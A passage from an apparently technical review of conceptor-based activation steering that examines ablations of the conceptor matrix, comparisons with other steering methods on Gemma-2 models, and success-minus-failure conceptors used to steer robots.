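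The results fit less well with the paper's view that AND needs concepts that overlap heavily. AND raised the probability of the combined option by 0.06 for the distant pair and by 0.05 for the related pair. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that, despite the gain for the distant pair, the model did not choose the combined option more often.

The contents of the AND matrices are also unclear. As in the 2024 experiments, the formula uses inverses that don't exist with so few examples, so the result depends on how the code handles the missing inverses.

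The composition tests have no additive baseline. To favour abortion over LGBTQ rights, such a baseline could subtract the LGBTQ rights vector from the abortion vector. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that single-direction methods have no principled way to combine concepts, but the tests don't show whether subtraction would have worked as well. The scores also come from the best setting for each operation, and the paper does not mention using separate questions to choose it.

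### Does the matrix do the work?

A steering rule often has several parts, and a comparison with the unsteered model can't tell which part caused the change. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this for a rule meant to suppress a behaviour:

h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m).

Here m is the mean activation on examples of the behaviour, and C is the conceptor computed from the same activations after subtracting m. The values α = 0.05 and β = 2 came from the earlier work on GPT-J and were used on two Qwen-2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

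The rule multiplies the deviation from m along each principal direction by 2(1 − s), where s is that direction's singular value, so it shrinks a deviation only if s is above ½. At these settings, the largest singular value in any of the 21 conceptors was 0.17, so the rule enlarged every deviation by a factor of at least 1.66 instead of filtering it.

They then removed the matrix C and kept everything else, which leaves h′ = m + 2(h − m). For four behaviours (sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy), they compared 480 pairs of answers with and without the matrix. Another language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. Across the 12 combinations of model and behaviour, the matrix changed the average rating by between −4.75 and +5.25 points, and every confidence interval included zero. The matrix changed the wording of 285 of the 480 answers but had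 no consistent effect on the behaviour.

This result applies to only one aperture, which fitted badly. On Llama, the largest singular value was only 0.002, so the conceptor did almost nothing, which shows why apertures don't carry over between models. With α = 0.2, the matrix's contribution, relative to the size of the change without it, would have risen from at most 8 per cent to at most 55 per cent. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no answers at the larger apertures, so their study doesn't show whether a well-chosen conceptor would reduce sycophancy or hallucination.

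The same control would be useful in the Gemma experiments. Where those experiments replace h with βCh, also testing βh would separate the effect of β from that of the conceptor.

Razdan and Balamurugan also confirm the earlier argument that soft removal doesn't hide information from a linear classifier. Newly trained classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after an edit with I − C, compared with 0.663 after LEACE.

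### Other ways to steer

No published test appears to compare conceptors with rotations, learned low-rank edits and other affine maps on the same language-model task. Two studies from October 2026 compare many of these methods on Gemma-2 models, but neither tests conceptors.

The first, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), uses the spread of the activations to filter a steering vector. The method starts with the mean activation for a concept and subtracts the average of the means for all the concepts in the data set. It then keeps only the part of this vector that lies in directions where the target concept's activations have more energy than those of the other concepts, and adds the result to the stream as usual. The table shows some of the results on Gemma-2 9B. The AxBench score combines expression of the concept, relevance and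 fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, and the emotion score runs from 0 to 100.

| Method | What it does to an activation | AxBench | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Nothing | 0.17 | 23.2 |
| Difference of means | Adds a vector | 0.48 | 78.9 |
| Spectral editing (SEA) | Keeps some directions and discards others | 0.24 | 24.8 |
| Linear-AcT | Rescales and shifts each number | 0.48 | 51.6 |
| Angular steering | Rotates it within a plane | 0.25 | 27.2 |
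| Xenos and colleagues' method | Adds a filtered vector | 0.84 | 89.4 |
| Prompting | Nothing | 1.03 | 76.7 |

Spectral editing is the most similar of these methods to a conceptor, because it also filters activations according to their covariances. It barely improved on the unsteered model. Conceptors might do better, and the researchers who ran the comparison were also testing their own method. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that filtering alone is a good way to bring out a concept that the prompt doesn't suggest.

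In a second experiment, Xenos and colleagues took most of the training examples for each concept from a single group of topics. The AxBench score of the unfiltered vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306, because the vector now pointed largely towards the topic, while the filtered vector scored 0.543. A conceptor computed from both poles does not protect against this topic bias, since it passes any direction in which its sentences vary strongly, even if the variation is unrelated to the concept.

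The broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used. It measures how strongly the answers express a concept and the side effects on fluency, general abilities and safety. No activation-steering method expressed concepts more strongly than a written prompt on either model without also causing more side effects. Yang and colleagues also found that methods that learn their intervention by training tended to offer a better trade-off than those that compute it directly from activations, as a conceptor does. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did not compare conceptors with prompting, which most users would try first.

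A conceptor can't reverse a component's sign, so affine maps that can are better candidates for replacing one concept with another. Gaintseva and colleagues report that two such maps switched concepts more reliably than standard vector addition in both language models and image generators.

The best results for conceptor steering come from robots. Miao and colleagues steer with the conceptor C_success AND (NOT C_failure), computing C_success from a robot's successful attempts at a task and C_failure from its failed ones. The combined conceptor favours one side of the contrast, unlike a conceptor computed from both sides pooled together. They used 15 attempts per task to compute the conceptors and choose the settings, then tested on 30 new attempts with different surroundings.

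The average success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and by more than 40 on real robots. The method did better than both adding a difference of means and fine-tuning the model on the same 15 attempts. Success means that the robot completed the task, which is a firmer measure than a classifier's rating of a text.

The real-robot figure comes from only three tasks with 15 trials each. In two of the three simulated test sets, Miao and colleagues used partly trained models because the fully trained ones seldom failed, so the gains may be smaller for a model that already works well. It is also unclear how far the gains would carry over to language models. No one appears to have tested this success-minus-failure kind of conceptor on refusals, jailbreaks or other safety behaviour in language models, or to have used a conceptor to steer one larger than the 20-billion-parameter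 GPT-NeoX.
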